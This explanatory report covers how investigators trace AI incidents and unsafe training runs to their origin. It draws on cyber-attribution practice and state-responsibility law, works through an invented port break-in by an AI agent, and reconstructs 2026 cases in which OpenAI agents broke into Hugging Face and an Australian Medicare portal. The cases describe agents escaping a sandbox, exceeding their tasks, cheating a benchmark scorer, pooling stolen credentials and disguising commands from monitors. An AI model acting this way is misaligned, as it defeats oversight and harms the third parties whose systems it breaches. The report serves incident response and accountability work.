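# Tracing AI incidents and unsafe training runs to their origin across borders

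## What it means to trace an AI event to its origin

When an AI system causes harm, or a company trains one in a dangerous way, victims and governments need to know where the event came from and who was behind it. Attribution means establishing both, with a stated degree of confidence. Investigators have attributed computer intrusions since the 1990s, and much of the method comes from that work. An added difficulty with AI events is that the computers, the company running the system and the company that trained the model are often in different countries, under different laws.

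In an invented example, a freight broker in Brazil runs an AI agent, which is a language model connected to software tools that let it take actions as well as answer questions. The agent's software runs on servers that the broker rents in Ireland, and it sends requests to a model that a US company trained and sells as an online service. The broker tells the agent to find cheaper berths for next month's cargo. The agent finds a weakness in the booking system of a port in Kenya, breaks in, moves other ships' reservations and corrupts the database. The port loses three days of bookings. Nobody in Brazil asked for the break-in or notices it.

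The port's engineers start with a network address in Dublin. From there, an inquiry can move through five levels of origin, each giving a further answer to "where did it come from?"

| Level | What investigators must establish | In the port case | Who probably holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Which computers sent the traffic | Rented servers in Ireland | The port and the hosting company |
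| Model | Which AI model drove the agent | A US model | The broker and the model's developer |
| Operator | Which person or organisation was running the system | The Brazilian broker | The hosting company and the developer, through customer accounts |
| Developer | Which organisation trained the model | The US company | The developer, or anyone able to compare models |
| State | Whether any state directed the event or must answer for it | Possibly none | Intelligence services and ministries |

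A jurisdiction of origin is a country whose law and authorities can reach the operator, the developer or the computers. The port case has three: Ireland, where police can order the hosting company to produce its customer records; Brazil, where a court can summon the broker; and the United States, where authorities can demand the developer's logs. Kenya, where all the damage occurred, has authority over little besides the port, so its investigators depend on foreign help from the second step onward. They may also succeed at one level and fail at the next. A leaked invoice could identify the broker but not the model, or a distinctive error message could identify the model when any of a million customers could have been using it.

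Even small disputes can raise legal questions that identifying the model and its developer doesn't answer. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes how an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. It was unclear who was legally responsible for a chatbot's statement and which country's courts and law applied, and the claim never went ahead.

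### Technical, political and legal attribution

The word "attribution" covers three different acts. Technical attribution uses evidence to determine, for example, which servers sent certain traffic and which account rented them. Political attribution is a government's decision to accuse someone in public. Legal attribution assigns responsibility to a person, company or state under a particular rule, using that rule's standard of proof.

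Two American examples show how much public attributions can differ in detail. In October 2012 Leon Panetta, then US defence secretary, gave a speech about Shamoon, a virus that had disabled 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco. A few paragraphs later he mentioned Iran's activity in cyberspace, and the international press reported that he had accused Iran of the attack. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) points out that Panetta had only hinted at this and offered no evidence connecting Iran to the virus. In May 2014, by contrast, the US Department of Justice indicted five members of a Chinese army unit, naming six victim organisations and detailing when the intruders took sensitive files. But prosecutors released few forensic details, fewer than Mandiant, a private security company, had published about the same unit fifteen months earlier.

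The indictment was a legal attribution to five individuals under US criminal law. Whether China was responsible under international law is a separate question with its own rule. A government with a strong technical finding can also stay silent because an accusation would expose a source or spoil a negotiation. Rid and Buchanan conclude that attribution "is what states make of it", meaning that the result depends on how much time, skill and political capital a government chooses to commit.

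### How cyber investigators reach a judgement

An investigation usually begins with an indicator, a trace that links an event to a source. The simplest indicators are network addresses, email addresses and domain names. Others have to be computed. A hash, for example, is a short signature computed from a file, and it stays the same as long as the file does. The port's engineers could use one to match a program on their server to one that somebody had found elsewhere. Investigators also look for combinations of actions that fit a known group, such as a certain style of deceptive email to junior staff followed by remote logins to other machines.

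An attacker's methods are stronger evidence of identity when few people could have used them. Researchers were reasonably certain that whoever wrote Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, also wrote a later spying program called Duqu, because the two shared key modules that were not widely available. Off-the-shelf attack code doesn't support that kind of inference. Habits can also help identify attackers. The five indicted Chinese officers had set their control servers to be inactive at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, on a schedule that matched business hours in Shanghai. Investigators widely use working hours and language traces as corroboration, but Rid and Buchanan warn that both are easy to fake.

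One case in Rid and Buchanan's article traces an intrusion nearly all the way from a machine to a state. In 2014 Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, was following an intruder who used the handle "cpyy". Registration data connected the handle to a man named Chen Ping. Hartley then found Chen's online photo album, where a folder labelled "office" held pictures of military hats and a building. He identified the building as a Chinese army unit's headquarters in Shanghai. The evidence for the later steps came from outside the malware. Rid and Buchanan find it convincing, but note that other leading security firms, including FireEye and Kaspersky, are more sceptical of research into online personas.

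Motive is harder to establish. The choice of target can offer a clue. Stolen credit card numbers suggest criminals, product designs suggest a competitor, and military plans suggest an intelligence service. Such clues produce competing hypotheses, which analysts have to test against each other and against their own prejudices. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who discover that local Shia activists carried out the Shamoon attack. The investigators might readily assume, without evidence, that Iran had directed them to do it. Forensic traces are thinnest at this step, which links the operator to a state.

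Uncertainty tends to grow as an inquiry moves from technical questions to political ones, and more log files do not necessarily reduce it. In the late 1990s, intruders entered the networks of the US Defense Department, NASA and several universities in a campaign known as Moonlight Maze. Investigators could not identify the government responsible from the digital evidence alone. They also used intercepted communications, human sources and past overhead images of suspect buildings, which they checked for recently installed communications equipment, and then attributed the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Few private companies have such sources, which is why Rid and Buchanan expect capable states to outdo even very good firms on the more political questions.

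Since the result is a matter of degree, investigators should state how likely it is. Rid and Buchanan recommend estimative language, the intelligence services' practice of giving the probability of each judgement in words and admitting what they do not know. For the port, a usable statement would grade each level separately. The traffic almost certainly came from the Dublin servers, based on the port's own logs. The broker very probably controlled those servers, based on the hosting company's records, though a thief could have taken over the account. Nothing so far suggests that a state was involved. A single grade of "high confidence" for the whole chain would make the other claims seem as well supported as the one about the servers.

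Tracing produces worse results when the work is rushed, when skilled analysts are scarce, or when the adversary is careful. Most of the persuasive public evidence that Rid and Buchanan examined existed because an intruder had made a mistake or had not thought about the traces a method would leave.

### When an act counts as a state's own

For the top level, lawyers generally start from *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Its articles are not a treaty, but the General Assembly took note of them in December 2001, and courts and governments cite them as the main statement of the law. The commission's annotated edition, *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), explains that the articles set the general conditions of responsibility, while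 other rules determine what a state may not do. A state is responsible when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

The conduct of state organs, such as an army, a ministry or an intelligence service, is always attributable to the state, even when their members exceed their authority or disobey orders. Private conduct normally is not attributable, but under article 8 it becomes so when the person was in fact acting "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" the state. Funding or sympathizing with a group does not meet that test. In 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to attribute the acts of the Nicaraguan contras in general to the United States, which had financed, trained and equipped them, because the United States had not had effective control of the operations in question.

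If the Brazilian navy had been running the agent, the break-in would probably be Brazil's act, even if every officer disapproved of it. Article 8 would apply if a ministry had hired the broker to break into the port, but if the ministry had only subsidised the broker's software, the break-in would remain a private act.

These rules are awkward to apply to an AI agent that exceeds its task, because the drafters had disobedient soldiers and contractors in mind. As Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency*, an AI system is property under current law, with no rights or duties of its own. The more natural reading treats the agent as an instrument of whoever runs it, so what the navy's agent does counts as the navy's conduct. The contractor's case is less clear. The commission's commentary on article 8 starts from the view that a state which gives lawful instructions to private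 persons does not generally take on the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. A ministry that had asked for cheap berths could rely on that. It would have a weaker argument if it had controlled the operation itself, because the conduct can then be attributed to the state even if its instructions were ignored.

A state can also be responsible for failing to stop others from causing harm from its territory. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the minefield and gave no warning. The court said a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Under this principle, Kenya would have to show that the attack came from Irish servers,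 that Ireland knew, and that Ireland could reasonably have stopped it and did not. Kenya would not have to show that Ireland directed the broker, or even who the broker was. Machine-level evidence and a dated warning might be enough.

How firmly this duty binds states in cyberspace is disputed. A UN group of government experts included a version of it among its voluntary norms in 2015, and some governments have avoided calling it law.

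### What AI changes

From here on, an AI incident means an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Legal definitions vary, and Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that several leave out near misses.

AI incidents differ most from ordinary cyber cases in that the system may have acted on nobody's orders. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US national standards institute (NIST), signals-intelligence agency (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA), defines a "control incident" as a significant action by a capable AI agent that goes beyond the limits of its task or oversight and that neither its operator nor an adversary directed. (The guidance uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence because of a recent executive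 order on official terminology, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.) An agent that makes unauthorised payments or moves machinery without permission meets this definition even if no hacking is involved.

Nobody can apply this label without first doing some attribution. NIST, NSA and CISA count an action as instructed if an outsider caused it by prompt injection (planting commands in material the agent reads) or by building a hidden trigger into the model. If a rival of the Kenyan port had hidden such a command on a shipping website, the port's logs would look the same, but the event would be a deliberate attack by the rival. Only a record of what the agent read and produced could distinguish the two cases, and the operator or the developer holds that record, not the victim.

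When an agent acts without instructions, its choice of target is also weaker evidence of motive. The agent chose the port for its weak software and cheap berths, not to serve any human interest, but investigators in Kenya would suspect a shipping line that gained from the altered reservations. Working hours are no better a guide to origin, since an agent can run all night.

The US definition describes the event from the operator's side and includes incidents that affect no outsiders. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies do advise developers to open channels for reports from affected third parties and to coordinate with those parties. However, the advice is voluntary, and a victim who cannot tell whose agent was involved does not know which channel to use.

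Copied weights make it harder to trace a model to its operator. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. In the port case the model ran as a service, so the US developer has the agent's requests in its logs. Had the broker downloaded the weights and run them in Dublin, the developer would have no logs, and thousands of other people might hold an identical file. Identifying the model would then lead investigators to the developer but not to the operator. NIST, NSA and CISA also tell developers to watch for channels through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. If that happened, investigators might find a machine and a model with no operator in the usual sense.

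The number of companies involved also complicates tracing. Tran gives the example of a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an open US model. If the chatbot gives out false health information, the firm's liability at home is fairly clear, but the American developer's liability is unsettled. Sidhu and colleagues note that signs of an incident can be spread across cloud providers, partner companies and application makers, so that none of them sees everything. Automated monitoring does not solve this problem. In one study they cite of generative AI cloud services, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

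Agents can lengthen the chain by themselves. In a hypothetical from Mukherjee and Chang, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. No court can hear a case against the agents. The user gave a general and lawful instruction, and the developer can argue that it sold a general-purpose tool. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine the agent's goals, predictions and safety design as evidence of the choices people made, and map who contributed what. That would help a court that already has the parties and records before it, but in a cross-border case most of the effort goes into getting them there.

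Some AI events have no victim who could prompt an inquiry. A training run is unsafe if it endangers outsiders, either through what happens during it or through what it produces, or if it breaks an agreed limit. One example is a run in which an agent escapes its test environment and damages someone's server, and the server's owner may complain. But a run that produces a model able to help design a weapon harms nobody on the day it ends, and neither does a run that exceeds a treaty cap on computing power. Cyber investigations normally start from a trace on a victim's network, and Rid and Buchanan observe that where nobody perceives damage, the inquiry may stop before it has properly begun. For an undeclared run in a closed data centre, outsiders have to work in the opposite direction, starting from a suspected company or building and from signs such as chip purchases and power use. They must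 first establish that there was an event at all.

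## The Hugging Face intrusion: how victim and operator matched their evidence

In July 2026 AI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public. Its staff cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later, without knowing who was behind it. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which also didn't know that they were responsible. They had got out of a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that was supposed to keep them off the internet while OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software. The two companies made the connection on 20 July by comparing what each had found.

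This case was easy in one respect. OpenAI had trained the models and was also running them, so identifying the operator also identified the developer.

### What Hugging Face knew on 16 July

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described a campaign that an autonomous agent system ran from end to end. The company recorded more than 17,000 events and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Its staff made a good guess that the attacking software was built on tools for security research. They could not identify the model, which might have been a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or one that anyone can download. Only a commercial model would have led them to a company with customer records.

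Much of the evidence came from outside Hugging Face's network. The agents had taken over a machine elsewhere and used it as a base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff recovered some of the agents' logs from that machine. They then matched the commands in those logs against their platform's records. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, puts the first recovered action at 02:28 on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July (all times are UTC). Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the same data, puts the total at 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters.

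The material was hard to read because the agents had encoded much of what they sent. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that staff found after working out the encoding. Commercial AI models did not help at first because their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands. Hugging Face ran the analysis on its own computers using GLM-5.2, a downloadable model.

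By mid-July, then, the company had an unusually full record of what the intruder had done. That record did not identify the intruder.

### From an internal alert to a shared incident

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it did so as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected its data.

At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity by accounts connected to Artifactory, an internal store from which agents in the sandbox could fetch software packages. Responders linked the activity to a run of ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can find and exploit software weaknesses, but had no evidence yet connecting it to Hugging Face. The flagged activity targeted OpenAI's own infrastructure and was not part of the earlier attack. Some of the agents active that day were running on a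 different model and had regained access with keys that the earlier attackers had left behind. OpenAI began to uncover the Hugging Face intrusion through this separate problem, six days after the intrusion had ended.

Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. A file from an earlier run led them to an account on an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The agents had kept tools and stolen data in this staging account. It belonged to a user of the service who had nothing to do with OpenAI's tests and whose login details had leaked onto the internet.

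On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from the staging account. They contacted Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced and disabled two of the credentials while dealing with its own intrusion. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had found the same staging account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory service. OpenAI announced the next day that it was responsible.

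Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, summarises a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in August. In his summary, the reply about the rotated credentials made OpenAI realise that the two incidents were one. OpenAI's written report is more cautious and fits the evidence better. In it, the credentials made this only "possible", and the hostname and staging account gave further support.

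### Why three matches were stronger than one

Each match had an innocent explanation.

| Indicator | What a match suggests | How it could arise without OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face credentials in the staging account | OpenAI's agents held what the intruder had stolen | Somebody else stole them and left them there |
| The staging account | The same party used it in both incidents | Two intruders found the same leaked login details |
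| OpenAI's Artifactory hostname | The activity passed through OpenAI's systems | Ordinary customer traffic, or a planted clue |

The credentials alone were weak evidence because stolen material from this intrusion was circulating in public, where people who had no part in the attack could obtain it. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes how one such group, a threat-intelligence team, captured two public repositories through its monitoring. The agents had used the repositories for storage. The team catalogued 544 objects in them and retrieved 510, including files taken from Hugging Face.

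Several matching indicators are less likely to be a coincidence than one. Suppose, for illustration, that each match had a one in 50 chance of occurring if the two incidents were unrelated. Three independent matches would then occur together by chance once in 125,000 cases (50 × 50 × 50).

But these three matches were not independent, because the credentials were stored in the staging account. If a second intruder had attacked Hugging Face and happened to use the same leaked account, OpenAI would have found the credentials there and Hugging Face would have seen the account, so one coincidence would have produced both matches. Together they should count for little more than one match, which brings the figure closer to one in 2,500. The hostname was stronger evidence, because a second intruder using the same account would have had no obvious reason to leave the name of an internal OpenAI service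 in Hugging Face's records.

Someone trying to frame OpenAI could still have produced all three, but they would have needed to know the hostname and have access to the staging account. Later evidence makes this implausible. OpenAI checked its own records of the test runs and published a table of its agents' actions, timed to the minute. According to the table, the agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's servers at 16:07 on 11 July and were collecting stolen cloud credentials from a public dataset at 17:58. The uploads that SC Media describes ran from 17:01 that day until 01:38 the next morning. A third party had recorded those upload times without relying on either company's logs.

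The match is also more credible because Hugging Face's post of 16 July named neither the hostname nor the staging account, so OpenAI could not have copied them from it. In addition, a company is unlikely to confirm something to its own disadvantage, as OpenAI did, on weak evidence.

### Machines and names that pointed to the wrong people

Hugging Face's logs did not lead directly to OpenAI because the agents worked from a machine at Modal, a company that rents out computing power. They had taken control of a container, a sealed-off software environment, belonging to a Modal customer whose application OpenAI describes as open to anyone without a login. An investigator who treated the last machine in the chain as the origin would have blamed Modal or this customer. Modal said that neither its platform nor the isolation between customers had been breached.

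The application's name was also misleading. Whoever deployed it had called it CyberGym, after another cybersecurity benchmark, and the customer files that the agents read at Hugging Face appeared to concern CyberGym and ExploitGym. Someone relying on these names could have concluded that the benchmarks' maintainers had run the test or supplied the machine.

Hugging Face had to correct its account of who hosted the sandbox. In the timeline Willison (2026) quoted on 28 July, the agents abused a sandbox on "a third-party provider's infrastructure". Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later version in which a user of the provider hosted the sandbox. According to that version, OpenAI ran the evaluation on its own infrastructure, and ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in operating it. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*,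 dates the change to 30 July. By then, he writes, Hugging Face had established that an unknown third party had deployed the application and that it offered an access point missing from the genuine CyberGym software, which distinguished the benchmark's developers from whoever had copied their work.

The correction came nine days after OpenAI's admission. Although the operator had been identified and was cooperating, Hugging Face was still working out who owned the intermediate machines. The person who deployed the Modal application remained unidentified, but this did not prevent the attribution to OpenAI.

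Account names could have misled investigators in the same way. On 10 July one agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them with others. Investigators who started from those credentials would have reached 14 people whose only connection to the intrusion was that their credentials had leaked. The agents also relayed traffic through public services, including one that takes screenshots of web pages.

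Still, these intermediaries were useful sources of evidence. Hugging Face's reconstruction would have been much worse without the logs on the Modal machine.

### Which model did what

Hugging Face could not tell from its side which model was driving the agents, or that more than one model was involved. OpenAI could, because its records connect each agent to the model behind it. OpenAI attributes the main chain of the intrusion to a research model that only a few of its staff used and that it never meant to release. It had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

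GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers, played a smaller part. One agent running on it checked leaked credentials and created a repository on Hugging Face. Another repeated an entry method that the research model's agents had found, and gained limited information about one server. Two more took small amounts of private data, and one of those two took only ten rows from a dataset. These agents ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have.

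It is clear who did what, but less clear how responsibility should be divided. The agents shared credentials and tools on an improvised message board inside Artifactory, and the agent that read the ten rows used a credential it had found there. An outsider who saw only that action would have blamed GPT-5.6 Sol for a theft that depended on other agents' work.

Victims can do little to check how blame is divided among models. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that division because the model it blames most is not for sale. No evidence suggests that OpenAI shifted the blame, but its claim relies mainly on its own records.

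### What METR and Redwood Research could check

OpenAI let in two outside organisations: METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at OpenAI's premises between late July and mid-August. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

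Hugging Face had inferred from the agents' commands that they wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. The agents had worked out how to generate the required answers within hours of setting up the board, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer. Hugging Face was right that the agents were cheating, but their specific motive was visible only in reasoning that OpenAI had recorded.

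The review was much less able to test OpenAI's account of its own conduct. OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. That period excluded the exchange of 20 July and the warning signs in OpenAI's training runs from May. OpenAI's own investigation was also out of scope, so the reviewers did not check when the company first had reason to suspect its agents. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or try to confirm it.

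OpenAI supplied all the transcripts and could remove non-public information from the review. The reviewers said that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted API credits and used about $400,000 worth. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI gave them a broader set, though a small share of the relevant activity was still missing. The transcripts were so long that the reviewers left much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

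Their finding about tampering matters for attribution based on developers' logs. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had at some point made it look as if it was running one command while it ran another. The cases they saw were small in scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors see. The two statements may be compatible, since a log can accurately preserve what an agent wrote and still mislead a reader about what the agent did. In either case, the victim's records are a valuable check, because disguising a command in a transcript does not change what the victim's server recorded.

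### Where the accounts disagree on dates

The accounts start on different dates because each reflects the records available. Hugging Face could not have seen the earlier stages, so its account starts on 9 July, with the first action it recovered. OpenAI's starts at 00:06 on 8 July, when its agents reached the public internet for the first time since the company rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July. The agents had already got online through the old version in May and June. Wijk and colleagues start with test runs launched on 7 July.

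A disagreement about the timing of events on the Modal machine is harder to explain. According to Dubach, Hugging Face dated the first recovered command with full administrative control to 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's table puts the first execution of any code there at 08:30 and the first confirmed administrative control at 11:34. Hugging Face had logs from the machine itself, which may have recorded activity that OpenAI missed. The gap of several hours doesn't change who was responsible, but it would matter if investigators had to match two sets of logs by time alone.

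Sources also disagree on when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face. Willison's summary of the conference talk lists the contact under 16 July, while the technical report gives 17 July. Accounts of the period covered by the outside review differ too. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives it as 7 to 13 July, omitting the precursor period from 26 June. Hugging Face revised its statement of how long the intrusion had lasted. The whole campaign took about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those inside Hugging Face's infrastructure.

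### If the operator had been silent, hostile or abroad

OpenAI called on 20 July to ask for leaked credentials to be cancelled, not to admit responsibility. If its staff had cleaned up the staging account without calling anyone, Hugging Face would have had only a hostname and a stranger's account, though it might eventually have recognised the hostname. Hugging Face named no suspect in its disclosure. OpenAI's announcement came five days after that disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

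Outsiders later found a similar match without access to either company's logs. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how the founders of Parse, a startup, learned on 11 September that OpenAI agents had tried to use their product in June. While looking for traces of those attempts, they found fragments of code hidden in chains of shortened web links. One chain decoded into a script that scanned Hugging Face's internal network, and another referred to OpenAI's internal Artifactory. With other researchers, they collected more than 80,000 fragments, and Hugging Face confirmed that the fragments matched material from its own investigation.

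These links had been public since July, so an operator that stayed silent might have been exposed eventually. But the founders already knew that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and that agents from the same company had used their product. Someone with no suspect would have had to find the links among millions of others and recognise an internal service by its name.

A hostile operator would have left less evidence. It could have wiped the Modal machine before Hugging Face reached it, or planted another company's hostname. OpenAI's agents tried to delete some of their traces, according to Swarm traces, but no human was directing a cover-up. A hostile operator could also have run a downloaded model on its own computers, so no developer would have had logs of the attack. The motive would have been easy to misjudge, because the agents had taken source code and cloud credentials and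 searched Hugging Face's internal messages, which looks like the work of a spy or a competitor.

Hugging Face and OpenAI are both American, and their staff could simply talk to each other. Evidence would have been harder to get from a foreign operator. Schneier asks readers to imagine the same attack by a Chinese company's model, and predicts an international crisis. Sending the hostname and the staging account to the suspected company might have produced a match, as it did with OpenAI, but a dishonest company would also have learned which records to destroy. US police could have demanded records from Modal, but they would have needed help from the other country's authorities to obtain the logs showing which model had acted and what instructions it had received.

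Without that help, investigators could have made a strong claim about the Modal machine and a weaker one about the company whose hostname had appeared. They could have said almost nothing about the foreign government, because the commands in Hugging Face's logs would have looked much the same whether a ministry had ordered the attack or, as in this case, nobody had.

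## The Australian Medicare portal: an intrusion found only in the developer's logs

Hugging Face's staff knew that somebody had broken in, but not who. In the Australian case, the victim seems not to have known that there had been a break-in. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an agent that OpenAI was running internally got into non-public parts of a website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the government agency responsible for Medicare, learned of this almost twelve weeks later, when OpenAI emailed it.

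### From the break-in to the announcement

OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the events using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released to parliament in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a national statistics body. It then got into the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 am, Australian time.

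| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the intrusion | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Agency staff confirm that the portal has the weakness OpenAI described | 88 |
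| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cyber officials know, nine days after the email | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August, which may be the same day in Californian time. Like other reports, it gives the delay before the email as 84 days, but that count runs from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email. The gap was 83 days when both dates are taken from the same country's calendar.

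For the first 54 days, OpenAI had not found the intrusion. For up to 29 more days, it had a record of the intrusion but did not tell Australia. The last 14 days passed inside the Australian government.

TechRadar describes the run as an internal test of the model's capabilities, but CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that the model bypassed safeguards during training. If CNA is right, the case was an unsafe training run as well as an AI incident.

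### What Services Australia had noticed

Services Australia had very probably detected nothing before the email. Its staff treated the message as a tip about a possible weakness and spent 14 September testing whether the weakness was real. That day the agency's chief information security officer gave other executives "an initial heads-up" about "a potential vulnerability". If staff had had an unexplained alert from June, they would have compared it with the email, but their messages up to 15 September contain no sign of one.

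The portal refused some of the agent's requests. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Albanese as saying that "blocks" were refusing the agent. But web servers routinely refuse requests automatically, and a logged refusal alerts nobody unless someone has set up a system to look for it.

An analyst who had examined the June traffic would still have struggled to identify its source. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) notes that the portal let anyone download statistics anonymously. According to OpenAI's email, the agent needed no private account or password even for the break-in, so the agency had no user record to check. Ordinary web logs record the time of each request, its text and the network address it came from. Even if the address had been registered to OpenAI, the analyst could not have told from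 it whether OpenAI or a customer was running the agent. Only OpenAI's records connected the requests to a particular model and task.

Outsiders can sometimes find an agent's traces without the developer's help. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki, which OpenAI now calls the "wiki incident". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and that the researchers used its edit history to rebuild pages that had since disappeared. An hour of requests to a busy public statistics service is far harder to notice, and the service publishes no history of its visitors.

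### How OpenAI found one run among billions

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI began a retrospective log search, checking stored records for events that nobody had recognised at the time. The review that found the Medicare intrusion covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026) reported that in early October OpenAI put the records it had to review at 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes, and the cost at more than $500,000 a day. That is about $15 million a month, which many smaller developers could not afford.

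Such a search works only if the developer has recorded, for each run, which model was acting, who launched it, what task it had, every command or web request with its time, and the replies. The requests show where the agent went. Without the replies, a reviewer could not easily distinguish a permitted download from one made after an earlier request was refused.

The records must also last until someone has a reason to check them. On 18 July, a developer that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost its record of the Medicare run, two days before OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Services Australia likewise needed records from June to check an email that arrived in September.

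According to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*, OpenAI is using AI to help search the records for unauthorised access or changes to websites, actions involving passwords, use of programming interfaces, and sensitive credentials. A search that could catch the Medicare run might first select every run that contacted a government website, then keep those in which the site refused a request and the agent later obtained something from the same site by another route. An AI model could read the remaining runs and pass the suspicious ones to people.

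The search needs several stages because intrusions are rare. Suppose a billion runs include 1,000 real intrusions. A test that catches 99% of the intrusions and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other runs would still raise about a million false alarms, so about one flagged run in 1,000 would be real. If a second, independent test had the same false-alarm rate and caught 95% of the intrusions flagged by the first, it would leave about 940 real cases and 1,000 false alarms, few enough for people to read. Together, the two tests would miss about 60 intrusions.

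A search like this is therefore much better at finding particular intrusions than at ruling out others. On 29 September, OpenAI's own review found that its agents had also entered a New South Wales government website in June and taken historical, non-public data on bushfires, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). The Medicare intrusion also happened in June, but OpenAI discovered it about seven weeks earlier. The Guardian attributed the gap between the two disclosures to the volume of data. The outside reviewers of the Hugging Face case found disguised commands in some transcripts, and such commands could hide other intrusions from an automated search.

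### What OpenAI said and what Australia confirmed

OpenAI's email named the operator and the developer at once, and Services Australia then had to find out whether OpenAI's account of the intrusion was true and complete.

By 15 September the agency's staff, with help from penetration testers (specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission), had confirmed that the weakness existed. This supports OpenAI's account of how its agent got in, but does not establish what the agent did next or whether anyone else had used the same weakness. TechRadar reports that on the same day the agency informed the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, which later assisted a forensic investigation.

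The main disagreement was over whether the agent had written files to an internal server. Albanese said that it had. OpenAI said publicly that the information accessed "included aggregate health statistics and internal file names", and Novaknown noted on the day of the announcement that OpenAI's published account did not corroborate Albanese's claim. But OpenAI had already conceded part of the claim privately, in an email to Services Australia that ABC News later obtained. OpenAI explained in the email that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface. The model could then read parts of internal program files and settings, list files, and "create and read back a small test file on the server".

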